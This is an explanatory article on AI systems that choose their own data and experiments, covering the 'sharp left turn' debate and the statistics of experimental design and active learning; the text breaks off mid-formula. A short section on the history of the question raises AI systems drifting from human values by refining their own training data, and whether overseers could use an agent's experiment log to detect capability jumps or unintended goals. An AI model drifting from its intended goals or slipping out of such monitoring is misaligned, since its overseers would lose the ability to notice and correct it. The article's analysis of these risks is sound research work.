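# Autonomous data collection by AI systems: is it a capability threshold, and can it be watched?

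## What it means for an AI system to collect its own data

In autonomous data collection, or self-directed data acquisition, an AI system chooses what to observe, test or train on, instead of people choosing for it. For example, a system might decide which chemical to synthesise next or assemble the documents for its own next round of training. In ordinary training, people pick the text, images and exercises the model learns from. Researchers who study AI risk are interested in this ability because a system that can find out what it does not know may learn more than it could from the data people gave it.

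### The loop and its vocabulary

Learning from data is a loop of choosing what to look at, running an experiment, observing the result, and updating on it. In the broad sense that suits AI, an experiment is any action an agent takes at least partly to get information, such as a laboratory assay, a training run, or a test move in a game. The experiment's design is the set of settings chosen before the result is known.

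A box of eight fuses, one of them blown, is enough to introduce the probability. Before any test the electrician has no reason to suspect one fuse over another, so the *prior*, meaning the probabilities held before the result, puts 1/8 on each. *Entropy* measures the uncertainty in those probabilities. The formula is H = −Σ p log₂ p and the unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty of one fair coin toss. Eight equally likely fuses carry 3 bits, while a coin that lands heads nine times in ten carries only 0.47. The electrician now passes a current through four of the fuses in a chain, and it flows. The *posterior*, meaning the probabilities after the result, puts 1/4 on each of the other four fuses, and the entropy has dropped to 2 bits. The test was worth one bit. Checking a single fuse would on average have been worth less, because seven times in eight it leaves seven suspects. (That average,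 computed before the test, is the design's expected information gain.)

In machine learning, a *label* is the right answer attached to an example, such as the word "cat" for a photograph of a cat. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions in each situation, such as "in this chess position, push the king's pawn seven times in ten". A *reward* is a numerical score for what happened, such as 1 for a win and 0 for anything else. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that adjusts a policy to get more reward.

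### Who makes each choice

What separates one kind of training from another, for present purposes, is who decides at each point in the loop.

| Choice | Fixed corpus | Curated data | Reinforcement learning in environments people built | Self-directed acquisition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Question or task | People | People | People | System |
| Source of data | People, in bulk | People, often item by item | People, who build the environment | System |
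| Design of each experiment | Nobody; the order is mostly random | People | System, through its actions | System |
| Running and observing | Automated pipeline | Automated pipeline | System | System, sometimes with human hands |
| Method of updating | People | People | People | People or system |
| When to stop | People | People | People | System |

Learning from observation and learning from action also differ mathematically in whether the learner can affect its data. *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026) describes learning from observation as a search for the parameters θ that minimise E[L(f_θ(x_in), x_tar)], the average error L between the model's prediction and the target, over examples x from a distribution D. The learner adjusts θ, but people set D, and the formula gives the learner no way to change it. In learning from action, the learner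 adjusts a policy π to maximise J(π) = E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)], where s is the situation, a the action, r the reward and γ a discount on later rewards. The policy affects which situations come up, and therefore what data the learner gets, though people usually still supply the reward and the environment. J also has no separate term for information, so an agent that maximises it gains nothing from evidence unless the evidence leads to reward later on.

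How much freedom the learner has varies even within reinforcement learning. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three settings. In the offline setting, the agent learns from a log of somebody else's behaviour and can't add to it. In the online setting, it learns only from the results of its own actions, and has to balance exploring against using what it already knows. With a simulator, it can query any action in any situation. This gives the agent the most freedom, yet the monograph treats it as removing the need for exploration, because the theory mostly concerns problems with a finite list of situations and actions, all of which the agent can sample. Choosing what to sample becomes hard when some situations or actions are difficult to reach, and harder still when nobody has listed the possibilities in advance.

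Dupoux and colleagues place current AI well short of the last column of the table. They say learning is "outsourced" to human experts. Engineers collect and filter the data, set the sequence of training stages, and build a new model when the old one no longer fits. An autonomous learner would have to source and curate its own data, manage its own training recipe, and monitor its own performance. They sketch what they call a blueprint for a controller, System M, that would track signals such as prediction error and uncertainty and switch the system between observing, acting and replaying memories.

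In their blueprint, Dupoux and colleagues propose to hardwire System M's core rule for when to explore and when to act, as evolution might have done in animals. Requiring an autonomous system to have written its own rules for choosing would exclude both their system and human infants. A more workable test is whether the system, rather than a person, picks the particular question, design or source based on what it has learned so far, even if people wrote the rule it uses to pick.

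### Neighbouring ideas and hard cases

*Synthetic data generation* means that a model produces its own training examples, for instance by rewriting its earlier answers and then training on the rewrites. The model may improve, but it gets no new information from outside itself. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, expects limits to how far AI systems can refine their data this way without running new experiments, much as scientific theory stalls without measurements from a new domain. The line between generating data and running experiments is less clear when the output is checked. If a model writes candidate proofs and a program verifies them, the model learns something new from each verdict, even though the verdict already followed from the axioms. Generating data therefore counts as experiment only when it is combined with checking.

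*Continual learning* refers to when a system updates, regardless of who chose the data. For example, a recommendation engine that retrains every night on whatever its users clicked is learning continually, but it does not choose its training data.

*Web retrieval* usually means fetching passages from an existing store to help answer a query. *What's the next frontier for Data-centric AI?* (Seedat, Liu and van der Schaar, 2025) contrasts this with what it calls proactive data acquisition, where the sources may be restricted, messy, changing or expensive, and the agent may need to plan an experiment with a human scientist. The paper also distinguishes proactive acquisition from active learning, in which the learner picks examples from a pool for people to label. Active learning normally assumes that the pool already exists, but the paper argues that getting a decent pool is the harder problem.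 Its example is predicting equipment failure in factories, where old sites have few sensors, the sensors drift, and safety rules limit where and when anyone can take a reading.

With those distinctions in hand, four cases test the definition.

AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and other board games, generated every game it trained on by playing against itself. But its designers chose the game, the reward and the length of training, and they gave it what Steven Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, describes as an integrated chess simulator with a hard-coded checkmate detector. AlphaZero therefore belongs with reinforcement learning in environments people built. It counts as collecting its own data only in that it designed its experiments, by choosing the moves.

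A laboratory robot that works through a chemist's list of assays does not count as collecting its own data, no matter how many it runs or how little supervision it needs. Software that reorders the list based on early results makes a real choice, but only among the chemist's options.

A browsing agent is harder to classify. The user sets the question, while the agent picks the searches, follows links and decides when it has read enough. Looking up a train time is retrieval, but an agent that spends a week tracing the source of a contaminant through agency files, requesting records nobody had pointed it to, is acquiring sources and designs under a question that a person set. Such an agent often keeps its findings only in its context, the text it has in view, and leaves its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) unchanged. This matters less than it may seem to, because a later training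 step can move the findings into the weights, as in *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience*, discussed below.

An agent that selects its own training corpus comes closest to the full definition. It decides which sources to use, what to discard and in what proportions to mix the rest, and it may run experiments by training small models to compare mixtures. People still commonly set the target and the budget. The definition therefore works better as a profile of which choices in the table a system makes in place of people than as a yes-or-no test.

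### Three factors, and an ambiguous phrase

How much a research effort learns in a given time depends on three factors. *Throughput* is the number of experiments it runs per unit of time. *Modelling efficiency* is how much it generalises from a given set of observations. *Exploration quality* is how informative its chosen experiments are. A laboratory that screens compounds for antibiotic action can raise throughput by buying more robots. It can raise modelling efficiency by fitting a better statistical model, so that it infers more about untested compounds from each result. It can raise exploration quality by no longer testing compounds whose results it could have predicted. A better model usually helps it choose experiments too. Exploration quality depends partly on general habits, such as looking for surprises, and partly on research taste, the specialist's feel for which experiments in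 a field are worth running.

One slow step can limit the benefit of improving the others. Suppose an AI system takes an hour to choose a training run that succeeds three times in four, while a human researcher takes a week to choose one that succeeds half the time. If the run itself takes three weeks, the system averages about 0.75 successes every 21 days and the researcher 0.5 every 28. The system produces only about twice as many successes per day, even though it chooses much faster and better.

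People use "sample efficiency" to mean both modelling efficiency and exploration quality, which makes the two easy to confuse. Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, uses it to mean how much data a learner needs to see in a domain before it becomes competent. This is modelling efficiency, because it applies regardless of where the data came from. Patel doubts that training has become much more efficient in this sense over the last few years and credits progress mainly to more and better data.

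Reinforcement learning researchers more often count interactions with an environment, so the choice of interactions affects the score. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, calls an algorithm sample efficient if it learns from few samples of the environment. It lists two ways to fall short: poor modelling, where a method uses a sample once and discards it, and poor exploration, where a method searches more or less at random without letting earlier samples guide it. Chen and colleagues use a formal measure, sample complexity, in all three of their settings. It is the smallest number of samples that guarantees, with high probability, an error below a set threshold. For an agent learning from a static log, this number depends on how well the agent generalises and how well somebody else's recorded behaviour covers the problem. For an online agent, it includes the samples the agent uses to explore.

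The number of environment samples an AI system uses does not by itself show whether it has become better at choosing experiments. In *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026), a language model first works by trial and error with its earlier attempts in view, and a second stage then trains that experience into the model without further contact with the environment. On 749 software tasks, it solved an average of 51.4 per cent at the first attempt, against 17.7 per cent for PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, and used 9.6 times fewer environment samples. This large reduction in samples could have come from choosing better trials, learning more from each trial, or both, and the headline comparison cannot separate these explanations.

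### Where the question came from

The question took its current form in a dispute on the forum LessWrong in 2023. In an essay, Pope criticised an analogy with human evolution that some writers used to predict a "sharp left turn", a sudden jump in AI capabilities after which safety methods would stop working. Pope argued that humans advanced so quickly because culture removed a barrier to passing on what each generation had learned, and that AI training has no comparable barrier to remove. Pope still allowed that progress could be fast if AI systems did AI research or were "deliberately seeking out new training data", for example through a rapid cycle of gathering and analysing biological data.

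In the discussion that followed, one side held that "autonomous learning" differs in kind from supervised learning, where the right answers come with the data. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with only pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics, and AlphaZero kept improving the longer it ran. Language models at the time had nothing similar, so the first method to make it work stably might bring an abrupt jump in capability. The other side replied that the distinction matters only when data are limited. As long as good text is plentiful and learning from it is cheaper, developers will use the text. If someone does find a much better method of autonomous learning, the jump will come from a sudden improvement in algorithms, which could happen anywhere.

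In one thought experiment from this debate, someone has a week to come up with a good new experiment in AI. In one version they must read the AI literature in random order, at exactly one second per word. In the other they read what they like, reread the confusing parts and stop to think. Nearly everyone would expect far more from the second week. The sceptics agreed that this was true of a human reader, but doubted that it carried over to the AI systems of the day. They guessed that most of the computation for those systems would still be best spent on predicting a huge body of text, and they saw no special reason to expect sudden leaps in self-directed study. Both sides could be right, because the thought experiment shows that choice is valuable to a learner who already knows how to choose, and the sceptics were discussing learners who mostly did not.

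Byrnes later returned to the argument, distinguishing between judging ideas by new external evidence and judging them by discernment, the sense of whether an idea is plausible and fits with what one already knows. Byrnes rejects the idea that counting an AI system's new laboratory datasets and training runs could show how far it has gone beyond human knowledge. On this view, research needs evidence, but discernment drives and directs it, because a researcher uses discernment to decide what evidence would be useful, how to get it and what to make of it. Of the three factors, such a count measures only throughput. This is a good objection to counting, but a weaker one to the idea that data collection matters, since much of what Byrnes calls discernment is skill at choosing what to collect.

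The first question this history raises is whether self-directed data acquisition is a bottleneck, an input whose shortage limits progress however plentiful the other inputs are. If it is, a system that acquires the ability could improve very quickly, and developers or regulators might treat that ability as a capability threshold, a preset level at which they require stronger safeguards. The question is far from settled. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* argues that data shortages would slow an explosive rise in AI capability but not stop it.

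The second question is what an observer can learn from the experiments an agent chooses. In Pope's view, current models get their values and goals much more from training data than from architecture, so a system that keeps refining its own data could drift away from human values. Pope therefore considered the data route riskier than the AI-research route, though still manageable. But an agent that picks its own experiments can leave a log of what it proposed, ran and dropped. Whether people could use that log to spot early signs of a jump in capability or of unintended goals depends on how closely the agent's choice of experiments reflects its abilities and goals.

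## What a well-chosen experiment is worth

Statisticians have studied how to choose experiments for about a century, starting with agricultural trials, and their theory can be used to quantify how well experiments are chosen. One measure of a design's worth is how many fewer measurements it needs than a careless design to reach the same precision. This saving varies enormously between problems.

### Fitting a straight line

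Suppose an engineer wants to know how much a metal rod lengthens per degree of heating. The engineer sets the temperature x, rescaled so that the allowed range runs from −1 to 1, and reads a length y = a + bx + noise. The noise has variance σ² and is independent from one reading to the next. The least-squares estimate of the slope b then has variance

σ² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

where x̄ is the average setting. The engineer may be unable to reduce σ², but the sum depends only on the settings. With half of n readings at −1 and half at 1, each reading contributes 1 and the sum is n. With readings spread evenly over the range, the squared settings average about one third and the sum is about n/3. So thirty readings at the two ends fix the slope as precisely as about ninety spread evenly.

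Most experiments have several unknowns, and a design that is good for one may be bad for another. In the general theory, a design ξ is the share of readings taken at each setting x, and f(x) is the vector of terms that multiply the unknowns. For the line, f(x) = (1, x). The *information matrix* is M(ξ) = E[f(x) f(x)ᵀ], where the average weights each setting by its share of readings. Its inverse, multiplied by σ²/n, gives the variances and covariances of the estimates.

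The experimenter has to choose which single number computed from the matrix to optimise. *Optimal experimental design* (Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk, 2024) lists the usual criteria. An A-optimal design minimises the average variance of the estimates, and an E-optimal design minimises the variance of the worst-determined combination of them. A D-optimal design maximises the determinant of M(ξ), which gives the joint confidence region for all the unknowns the smallest possible volume. Switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit can change which design is A-optimal but never which is D-optimal. A G-optimal design minimises the largest variance that a prediction has anywhere in the range.

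Somebody who cares about the unknowns would naturally choose D, and somebody who cares about predictions would choose G. In 1960 Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved that the two get the same designs. For a model with d unknowns, their *equivalence theorem* makes these three statements equivalent:

1. ξ maximises det M(ξ).
2. ξ minimises the maximum over x of f(x)ᵀ M(ξ)⁻¹ f(x).
3. The maximum over x of f(x)ᵀ M(ξ)⁻¹ f(x) equals d.

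The expression in the last two lines is the variance of the prediction at x, in units of σ²/n. *Combinatorial Pure Exploration with Full-Bandit or Partial Linear Feedback* (2020) explains that d is the target because the average of this expression over the design's own settings is always d, so its maximum can't be below d. The third statement also lets an experimenter check a proposed design without comparing it with every possible rival, as *The Statistical Compass* (2026) points out.

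For the rod, d is 2. Readings at the two ends give a prediction variance of 1 + x², which peaks at 2, so the design passes. Even spacing gives 1 + 3x², which reaches 4 at the ends, so it fails. Its variance exceeds 2 near the ends, so the engineer also learns to move readings there.

The theorem allows any fractional shares, but a real experiment has whole numbers of readings, so the engineer may have to round. More seriously, the theory depends on the model being linear in its unknowns. Suppose we want to measure the rate θ at which a drug leaves the blood, with concentration e^(−θt) at time t. A single noisy reading is most informative at t = 1/θ, so the experimenter needs to know θ to choose the best time to measure it. Huan and colleagues describe several ways around this, such as designing for a best guess of θ, designing for the worst case, or putting a prior on θ and averaging over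 it.

### Expected information gain

In 1956 the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed a criterion that works for any model with a prior: expected information gain, the average drop in entropy from the fuse-box example. In symbols, it is

EIG(ξ) = H(θ) − E[H(θ | y, ξ)]

Here θ is whatever the experimenter wants to know and y is the result. The same quantity equals H(y | ξ) − E[H(y | θ, ξ)], which is often easier to use. A good experiment has a result that is hard to predict now but would be easy to predict for someone who knew θ. A coin toss has an unpredictable result, but knowing θ would not help to predict it, so its expected information gain is zero. The expected gain is never negative, though an individual result can leave the experimenter more uncertain than before.

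Suppose a biologist has listed 20 equally likely mechanisms by which a compound might kill a bacterium. The uncertainty is log₂ 20 = 4.32 bits. A yes-or-no test gives at most 1 bit, and only when both answers are equally likely. Four tests can distinguish at most 16 mechanisms, so even with the best choices the biologist needs up to five tests, and 4.4 on average. A test for a single mechanism would give only 0.29 bits, and testing the mechanisms one at a time takes more than ten tests on average.

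If each test gives the wrong answer one time in ten, noise removes 0.47 bits of information per test, the entropy of the biased coin in the previous section. That leaves at most 0.53 bits per test, and dividing 4.32 by 0.53 gives about 8 tests instead of 5. This estimate is optimistic, because it assumes that every test splits the remaining probability evenly and because the biologist can never be completely sure. *Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests* (2016) notes that with noisy tests, some chance of error can remain after the experimenter has run every available test.

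Bits measure knowledge, which is not always the experimenter's goal. *Bayesian Adaptive Exploration* describes Lindley's criterion as suited to experiments whose purpose is simply to learn about a phenomenon. But the biologist may have to decide whether to take the compound into clinical trials. A test that splits the mechanisms ten and ten gives a full bit, but it is worthless for that decision if the trial would go ahead whatever the result. A test for the one mechanism that would also poison human cells gives only 0.29 bits, but it could be worth far more.

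The *value of information* captures this difference. It is the expected loss from the best decision now, minus the expected loss from the best decision after seeing the result. *Active Inference as Context Acquisition for AI Agents* (Dutta, Ramachandran and Sra, 2026) uses it as a stopping rule for AI agents that can ask questions or call tools before acting. The agent does so only if the value exceeds the cost. The paper also shows that the value of information equals the expected information gain when the "decision" is to state a probability for each possibility and the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true one.

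### Planning ahead or adapting

An experimenter using a *fixed* design chooses every experiment before seeing any results, while one using an *adaptive* design chooses each experiment in light of earlier results. Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, say adaptive designs usually do better. The size of the advantage depends on which experiments are available.

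Suppose one of a pipe's 20 sections is blocked, and a gauge at any joint shows whether the blockage is upstream or downstream. An engineer who has to choose all the joints in advance must measure at all 19 to be sure of locating it. If the engineer can choose each joint after seeing the previous reading, five readings are enough, starting near the middle and roughly halving the remaining stretch each time.

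But if a single test could check any group of sections at once, adapting would hardly help. The engineer could number the sections in binary and run five tests chosen in advance, each checking all the sections with a 1 in a particular digit. Adapting doesn't help at all with the rod if the model is linear, the noise is normally distributed with known size, and the prior is normal. The values of the readings then change the best estimate of the slope but not the uncertainty around it, so early values don't help the engineer decide where to take later readings.

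The standard way to adapt is *greedy*, which means running the experiment with the highest expected immediate information gain at each step. This can fail badly when an experiment is useful only in combination with others. *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* (Golovin, Krause and Ray, 2010) gives an example that works roughly as follows. A biologist has 1,024 possible mechanisms, numbered in binary, and ten assays that each read one digit of the correct mechanism's number. The reagent comes from one of two batches, and one batch inverts every reading. A calibration run would identify the batch. The biologist can also test for any single mechanism directly.

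Calibration reveals nothing about the mechanism, so its immediate gain is zero. A digit assay run before calibration also gains nothing, because its reading could mean either digit. A direct test of one mechanism gains very little, but more than zero, so the greedy biologist keeps choosing direct tests and needs about 512 of them on average. Calibrating first and then running the ten assays takes 11 experiments. Choosing greedily by value of information fails in the same way.

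One remedy is to change what the greedy rule counts. Golovin and colleagues link every pair of hypotheses that the experimenter needs to tell apart, and choose the test that cuts the most links. A test cuts a link when it rules out at least one of the two hypotheses. In the example, a hypothesis is a mechanism together with a batch, and calibration cuts three-quarters of the links. Another remedy is to look further ahead. Rainforth and colleagues describe methods that use simulated experiments to train a policy to maximize the total information gained over a whole series, and report that these policies have outperformed greedy choice. *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (Kriz, Berthon and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to language models.

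### When the greedy rule is safe

Greedy choice does carry a guarantee when experiments have diminishing returns. The formal condition is *adaptive submodularity*, which Golovin and Krause (2010), in *Adaptive Submodularity*, define using Δ(e | ψ), the expected benefit of experiment e after the observations ψ. The condition is that

Δ(e | ψ) ≥ Δ(e | ψ′)

whenever ψ′ contains all the observations in ψ and possibly more. In other words, waiting never makes an experiment more valuable. Temperature sensors in a building often work like this, because each new sensor covers less new ground than it would have if placed first. The calibration run breaks the condition if the biologist counts only bits about the mechanism, since it becomes useful after a digit assay.

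If the condition holds and no experiment has a negative expected benefit, the greedy rule achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the expected benefit of the best policy with the same number of experiments. Golovin and Krause prove that when the goal is to find the one true hypothesis with noiseless tests, the greedy rule needs on average at most (ln(1/p) + 1)² times as many tests as the best policy, where p is the prior probability of the least likely hypothesis. Earlier analyses that they cite give bounds in which the logarithm is not squared.

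These are worst-case guarantees, and they can be very loose. For the 20 mechanisms the factor is about 16, which is no help because checking them one by one would take fewer experiments than the guarantee allows. The guarantees become useful when the list is long, because the factor grows slowly. Nobody is likely to find a fast method with a much better guarantee. Golovin and colleagues cite a proof that beating a logarithmic factor is NP-hard, which means that a fast general method for doing so would also solve a large class of problems that computer scientists believe have no fast solution.

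Without diminishing returns, results can be much worse. Golovin and Krause describe "treasure hunting" problems, in which groups of observations jointly encode the treasure's location in a complicated way. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no fast method can guarantee a good result on all of these problems. Scientific research plausibly contains both kinds of problem. Screening similar compounds has diminishing returns, while building a new instrument is closer to calibration, because it is useful only through the experiments it makes possible.

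### When the true explanation is not on the list

Every calculation so far assumes a *closed hypothesis space*, in which the experimenter has listed the possible explanations in advance. If the true explanation is missing from the list, choosing experiments well based on it can make things worse.

When the engineer fits a straight line to the rod's readings, expected information gain favours the two ends of the range whatever the prior. Rainforth and colleagues use this as an extreme example of the danger. If the true relationship is y = x², readings at −1 and 1 both average 1, so the fitted line is flat at 1, while the true value in the middle is 0. Further readings at the ends only make the engineer more confident in the flat line. The ninety evenly spread readings that looked wasteful would have shown the curve.

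The same happens with the biologist's list if the real mechanism isn't on it. If the tests make no errors, the answers may eventually contradict all 20 entries, which reveals that something is wrong. But if the biologist expects one answer in ten to be wrong, a few contradictions look like noise, and the probability can settle on whichever listed mechanism fits best. Entropy falls towards zero in that case too, so low uncertainty within the model is poor evidence that the model is right.

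An experimenter who knows which alternative to worry about can get a good deal of protection for a small loss of precision. Moving a tenth of the rod readings to the middle would expose the curve and raises the variance of the slope by only about 11 per cent. If the engineer includes a curved term in the model from the start, the D-optimal design puts a third of the readings at each end and a third in the middle. Neither step helps against an alternative that nobody has thought of. Rainforth and colleagues acknowledge that simple heuristics can work better than their framework when nobody can build an accurate model, and say that few practical methods exist for limiting the damage from an inaccurate one.

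This limits how far the theory applies to open-ended research, where much of the skill is in coming up with the right hypothesis. Expected information gain can rank experiments that separate known explanations, but it doesn't count the value of a result that would suggest a new one.

### Questions that watching cannot answer

In the examples above, careless data are a slow way to an answer. For some causal questions, passive data never lead to one.

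Suppose a biologist finds that the activity of two genes, A and B, rises and falls together across cells. Both levels follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. If A drives B, then B = 0.8A + noise, where the noise has variance 0.36. If B drives A, then A = 0.8B + noise, with the same noise variance. Both accounts predict the same joint distribution, so every measurement is equally probable under either. Passive measurements therefore can't change the odds between the two accounts, however many cells the biologist measures, and the expected information gain from each one is zero.

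Now suppose the biologist sets the level of A at random. If A drives B, then B still varies with A. If B drives A, the correlation disappears, because B no longer influences A. Provided that one of the two accounts is right, this single intervention shows which, given enough cells to detect a correlation.

Passive data can sometimes show which gene affects the other. If the noise is not normally distributed, the two directions can produce different patterns in the data. A third variable can also help. If A and B are unrelated in general but become related among cells with the same level of C, then C is probably a common effect of both. But the intervention is less conclusive if some unmeasured factor might drive both genes. If such a factor were responsible, the link would also disappear when the biologist randomises A, and telling the explanations apart would require a second experiment,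 on B.

In *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012) worked out how many experiments it takes to map all the causal links among N variables. They assumed no unmeasured common causes, no feedback loops, no bias in which cases enter the sample, and enough data in each experiment to tell exactly which variables are independent.

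When experimenters randomise a variable, they can see what it influences but not what normally influences it. Randomising exactly one of two variables therefore tests whether that one affects the other. Randomising neither shows whether the two are directly linked, and randomising both gives no information about the pair. To be sure how two variables are related, the experimenter needs either a test in each direction, or a test in one direction and an experiment that randomises neither.

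If each experiment can randomise only one variable, N − 1 experiments are enough to identify the causal links among N variables, when N is more than two. Choosing each experiment in light of earlier results doesn't reduce that number in the worst case. If an experiment can randomise any number of variables at once, log₂ N + 1 experiments (with log₂ N rounded down) are enough, and in the worst case all of them are needed. With eight variables, for example, the experimenter can number them in binary and run three experiments, one for each digit, randomising the four variables that have a 1 in that place. Any two numbers differ in at least one digit, so at least one experiment randomises exactly one of the pair. A fourth experiment, which randomises nothing, shows which pairs are linked. For 1,024 variables, this method takes 11 experiments, compared with 1,023 when randomising one variable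 at a time.

Practical limits reduce this saving. Suppressing 512 genes at once would probably kill the cell. If the biologist can randomise at most 16 of the 1,024 at a time, Eberhardt and colleagues' formula for this case gives 191 experiments. Their results also cover only the number of experiments, and each experiment may need a great many cells.

### How far more data can replace better choices

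These examples fall into three regimes, depending on whether extra throughput can make up for poor choices.

In the first case, good design reduces the number of readings needed by a constant factor. The engineer who spreads readings evenly can match the better design by taking three times as many. That matters when each reading costs a million dollars, but a laboratory with enough robots can just take the extra readings.

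In the second, good design makes the number of experiments grow with the logarithm of the number of possibilities. Halving a list of a million hypotheses repeatedly takes about 20 tests, while going through it one by one takes about 500,000 on average, so the one-by-one approach would need 25,000 times the throughput to finish as quickly. The saving is this large only if good tests are rare among the available ones. If every available test splits the list into random halves, picking tests blindly works nearly as well, and the biologist with 20 mechanisms would need between five and six tests on average instead of 4.4. Labelling examples for a machine-learning system can fall anywhere between these extremes, which is one reason active learning saves much more labelling on some problems than on others.

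In the third case, passive data cannot answer the question, and collecting more of it does not help. A system that learns only from text can still answer some of these questions, because scientific papers report the results of interventions that other people made. For example, it can learn from papers that one gene drives another without running the experiment itself. If nobody has run the relevant experiment yet, the system or somebody else has to run it.

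## How many labels active learning saves

Theorists measure what active learning saves by working out a problem's *label complexity*, the number of labels a learner needs to reach a given error with a given confidence. They compare active learners with a *passive* learner, which gets labels for randomly drawn examples.

### A cut-off and a hidden band

Suppose a metal part breaks above some unknown load. Loads run from 0 to 1, all equally common, and each test labels one load "holds" or "breaks". The learned rule may be wrong on at most one load in a thousand, so its cut-off has to be within 0.001 of the true one.

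A passive learner gets there once it has a labelled example within 0.001 of the true cut-off on each side, because any cut-off between those two examples will do. The chance that n random draws all miss a given stretch of length 0.001 is 0.999ⁿ. To hit both stretches with 95 per cent probability, the learner needs 2 × 0.999ⁿ to be at most 0.05, which takes about 3,700 labels. (If it guesses the midpoint of the remaining gap, about 1,500 are enough.)

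An active learner, which chooses what to test, can use binary search. Each test gives one label and halves the remaining stretch, so after ten tests the stretch is 1/1,024 of its original length. For an error of one in a million, a passive learner needs about 3.7 million labels and an active learner needs about 20. If ε is the error, the number of labels grows as 1/ε for the passive learner and as log(1/ε) for the active one.

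Choosing which examples to label reduces the number of labels needed, but not necessarily the number of examples. In the usual *pool-based* setting, the learner can only request labels for examples it has already collected. It still needs about 3,700 examples to have some close enough to the cut-off, but it can sort them and search for the cut-off with 12 label requests. This saves a lot if the examples are X-rays and each label takes a radiologist's time, but little if the examples themselves are expensive to collect.

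A learner that can make *membership queries*, meaning it invents its own examples, doesn't need a pool to search. *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* (Wang and Dughmi, 2026) points out that such a learner still needs to know which examples occur, because its error depends on those examples, and they could all fall in a range it never queried.

Now suppose the part breaks only when it vibrates within a narrow band of frequencies, 0.001 wide, between 0 and 1. If the part holds in a test, that rules out only nearby frequencies. A learner that works along the range in steps of 0.001 needs up to about 1,000 tests, and 500 on average. Random testing takes 1,000 on average to hit the band once. The expected information gain from the first test is only about 0.011 bits, compared with 1 bit for the first test of the cut-off. Wang and Dughmi show that learning intervals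 takes on the order of 1/ε queries in the worst case, even when the learner can invent its own queries.

Nearly all of these tests are needed to find the band. Once one test has hit it, two binary searches locate its ends. If the band is known to cover at least a tenth of the range, nine evenly spaced tests are sure to hit it, and fewer than thirty tests in total are enough for an error of 0.001.

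This explains how a more optimistic theorem can also be true. *Activized Learning* (Hanneke, 2012) proved that without noise, any passive learning algorithm can be turned into an active one that eventually needs far fewer labels, whatever the true rule (trivial cases aside). The theorem covers all the usual families of rules, including intervals. But for a narrow band, the savings begin only when the target error is well below the band's width, which isn't known in advance. Until then, the learner does just as well by always answering "holds", which is right 99.9 per cent of the time. Whether the other 0.1 per cent matters depends on the consequences of being wrong in those cases.

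### The disagreement coefficient

The *disagreement coefficient*, which Hanneke introduced in 2007, puts a number on the difference between the two problems. Let h* be the best rule in the *hypothesis class*, the set of rules the learner considers. Take every rule in the class that differs from h* on at most a share r of examples, and let D(r) be the share of examples on which at least two of these rules disagree. The coefficient is

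θ = sup D(r)/r, over all r > ε

For the cut-off, rules within r of the best one lie up to r above or below it and disagree only on a stretch of length 2r, so θ is 2. For a band no wider than ε, every other very narrow band is nearly as good, wherever it lies. Together these rules disagree over the whole range, so D(r) is 1 and θ is 1/ε, or 1,000 in the example. For a band that covers a tenth of the range, θ is 10.

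The standard method, which Cohn, Atlas and Ladner published in 1994, shows how θ affects the number of labels. The learner keeps every rule that fits the labels so far, and requests a label only when the remaining rules would give an example different labels. If these rules all have an error of at most r, a passive learner needs roughly d/r new labeled examples to halve that bound, where d is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of examples that the class can label in every possible way. The remaining rules disagree on only a share θr of those examples, so the active learner requests about θd labels. It repeats this log₂(1/ε) times to reach an error of ε, requesting about θ d log₂(1/ε) labels in total.

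Cut-offs have a VC dimension of 1, so the total is about 20. Intervals have a VC dimension of 2, so the total for the narrow band is about 20,000. That is more than a passive learner needs, so the bound does not guarantee any saving.

The coefficient depends on the distribution of the examples as well as on the rules. Hanneke and Yang (2014) proved in *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* that its largest value over all distributions is the smaller of 1/ε and the *star number*. The star number is the size of the largest set of examples for which some rule in the class has, for each example, another rule in the class that disagrees with it on that example and no other in the set. It is 2 for cut-offs, about 2/w for intervals at least w wide, and infinite for intervals of any width. Without noise, label complexity grows only as log(1/ε) if the star number is finite. If it is infinite, the learner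 must request on the order of 1/ε labels for some distribution, as in passive learning.

Most classes people use in practice have an infinite star number, including straight lines that divide points in a plane. If all the examples lie on a circle, a line can separate any one of them from the rest, so a pool-based learner may have to check them one at a time. If the learner can also ask about points off the circle, it can narrow down the line's position by something like binary search, and Wang and Dughmi report that the number of labels falls from order 1/ε to order log(1/ε). In this case, a learner that directs its own data acquisition gains exponentially from writing its own questions instead of picking from a collection.

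A large enough pool of unlabelled examples can sometimes do the same job. Sharma (2026), in *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?*, studied flat boundaries through a fixed origin in n dimensions. If the examples cover every direction or its opposite, and no such boundary contains a positive share of them, a pool-based learner needs only on the order of log(1/ε) labels for a given n. But in three or more dimensions, for any number of unlabelled examples the learner fixes in advance, there is a distribution that meets both conditions and for which it needs on the order of 1/ε labels. Even when the directions are evenly spread, the number of unlabelled examples that Sharma's method uses grows exponentially with n.

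Restricting the class of models also saves labels. *Active Learning for Decision Trees with Provable Guarantees* (2026) gives an algorithm for decision trees whose label count, under certain assumptions, grows only as a power of the logarithm of the dataset's size.

### Adding noise

The counts so far assume that every label is correct and that some rule in the class is perfect. In practice, labellers make mistakes, and often no rule in the class fits exactly. Let ν be the error rate of the best rule in the class, whatever the cause, and suppose the learner wants an error of at most ν + ε. For any class with a finite VC dimension d greater than 1, *Importance Weighted Active Learning* (2008) gives a proof that some distribution forces every active learner to request on the order of

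d ν²/ε²

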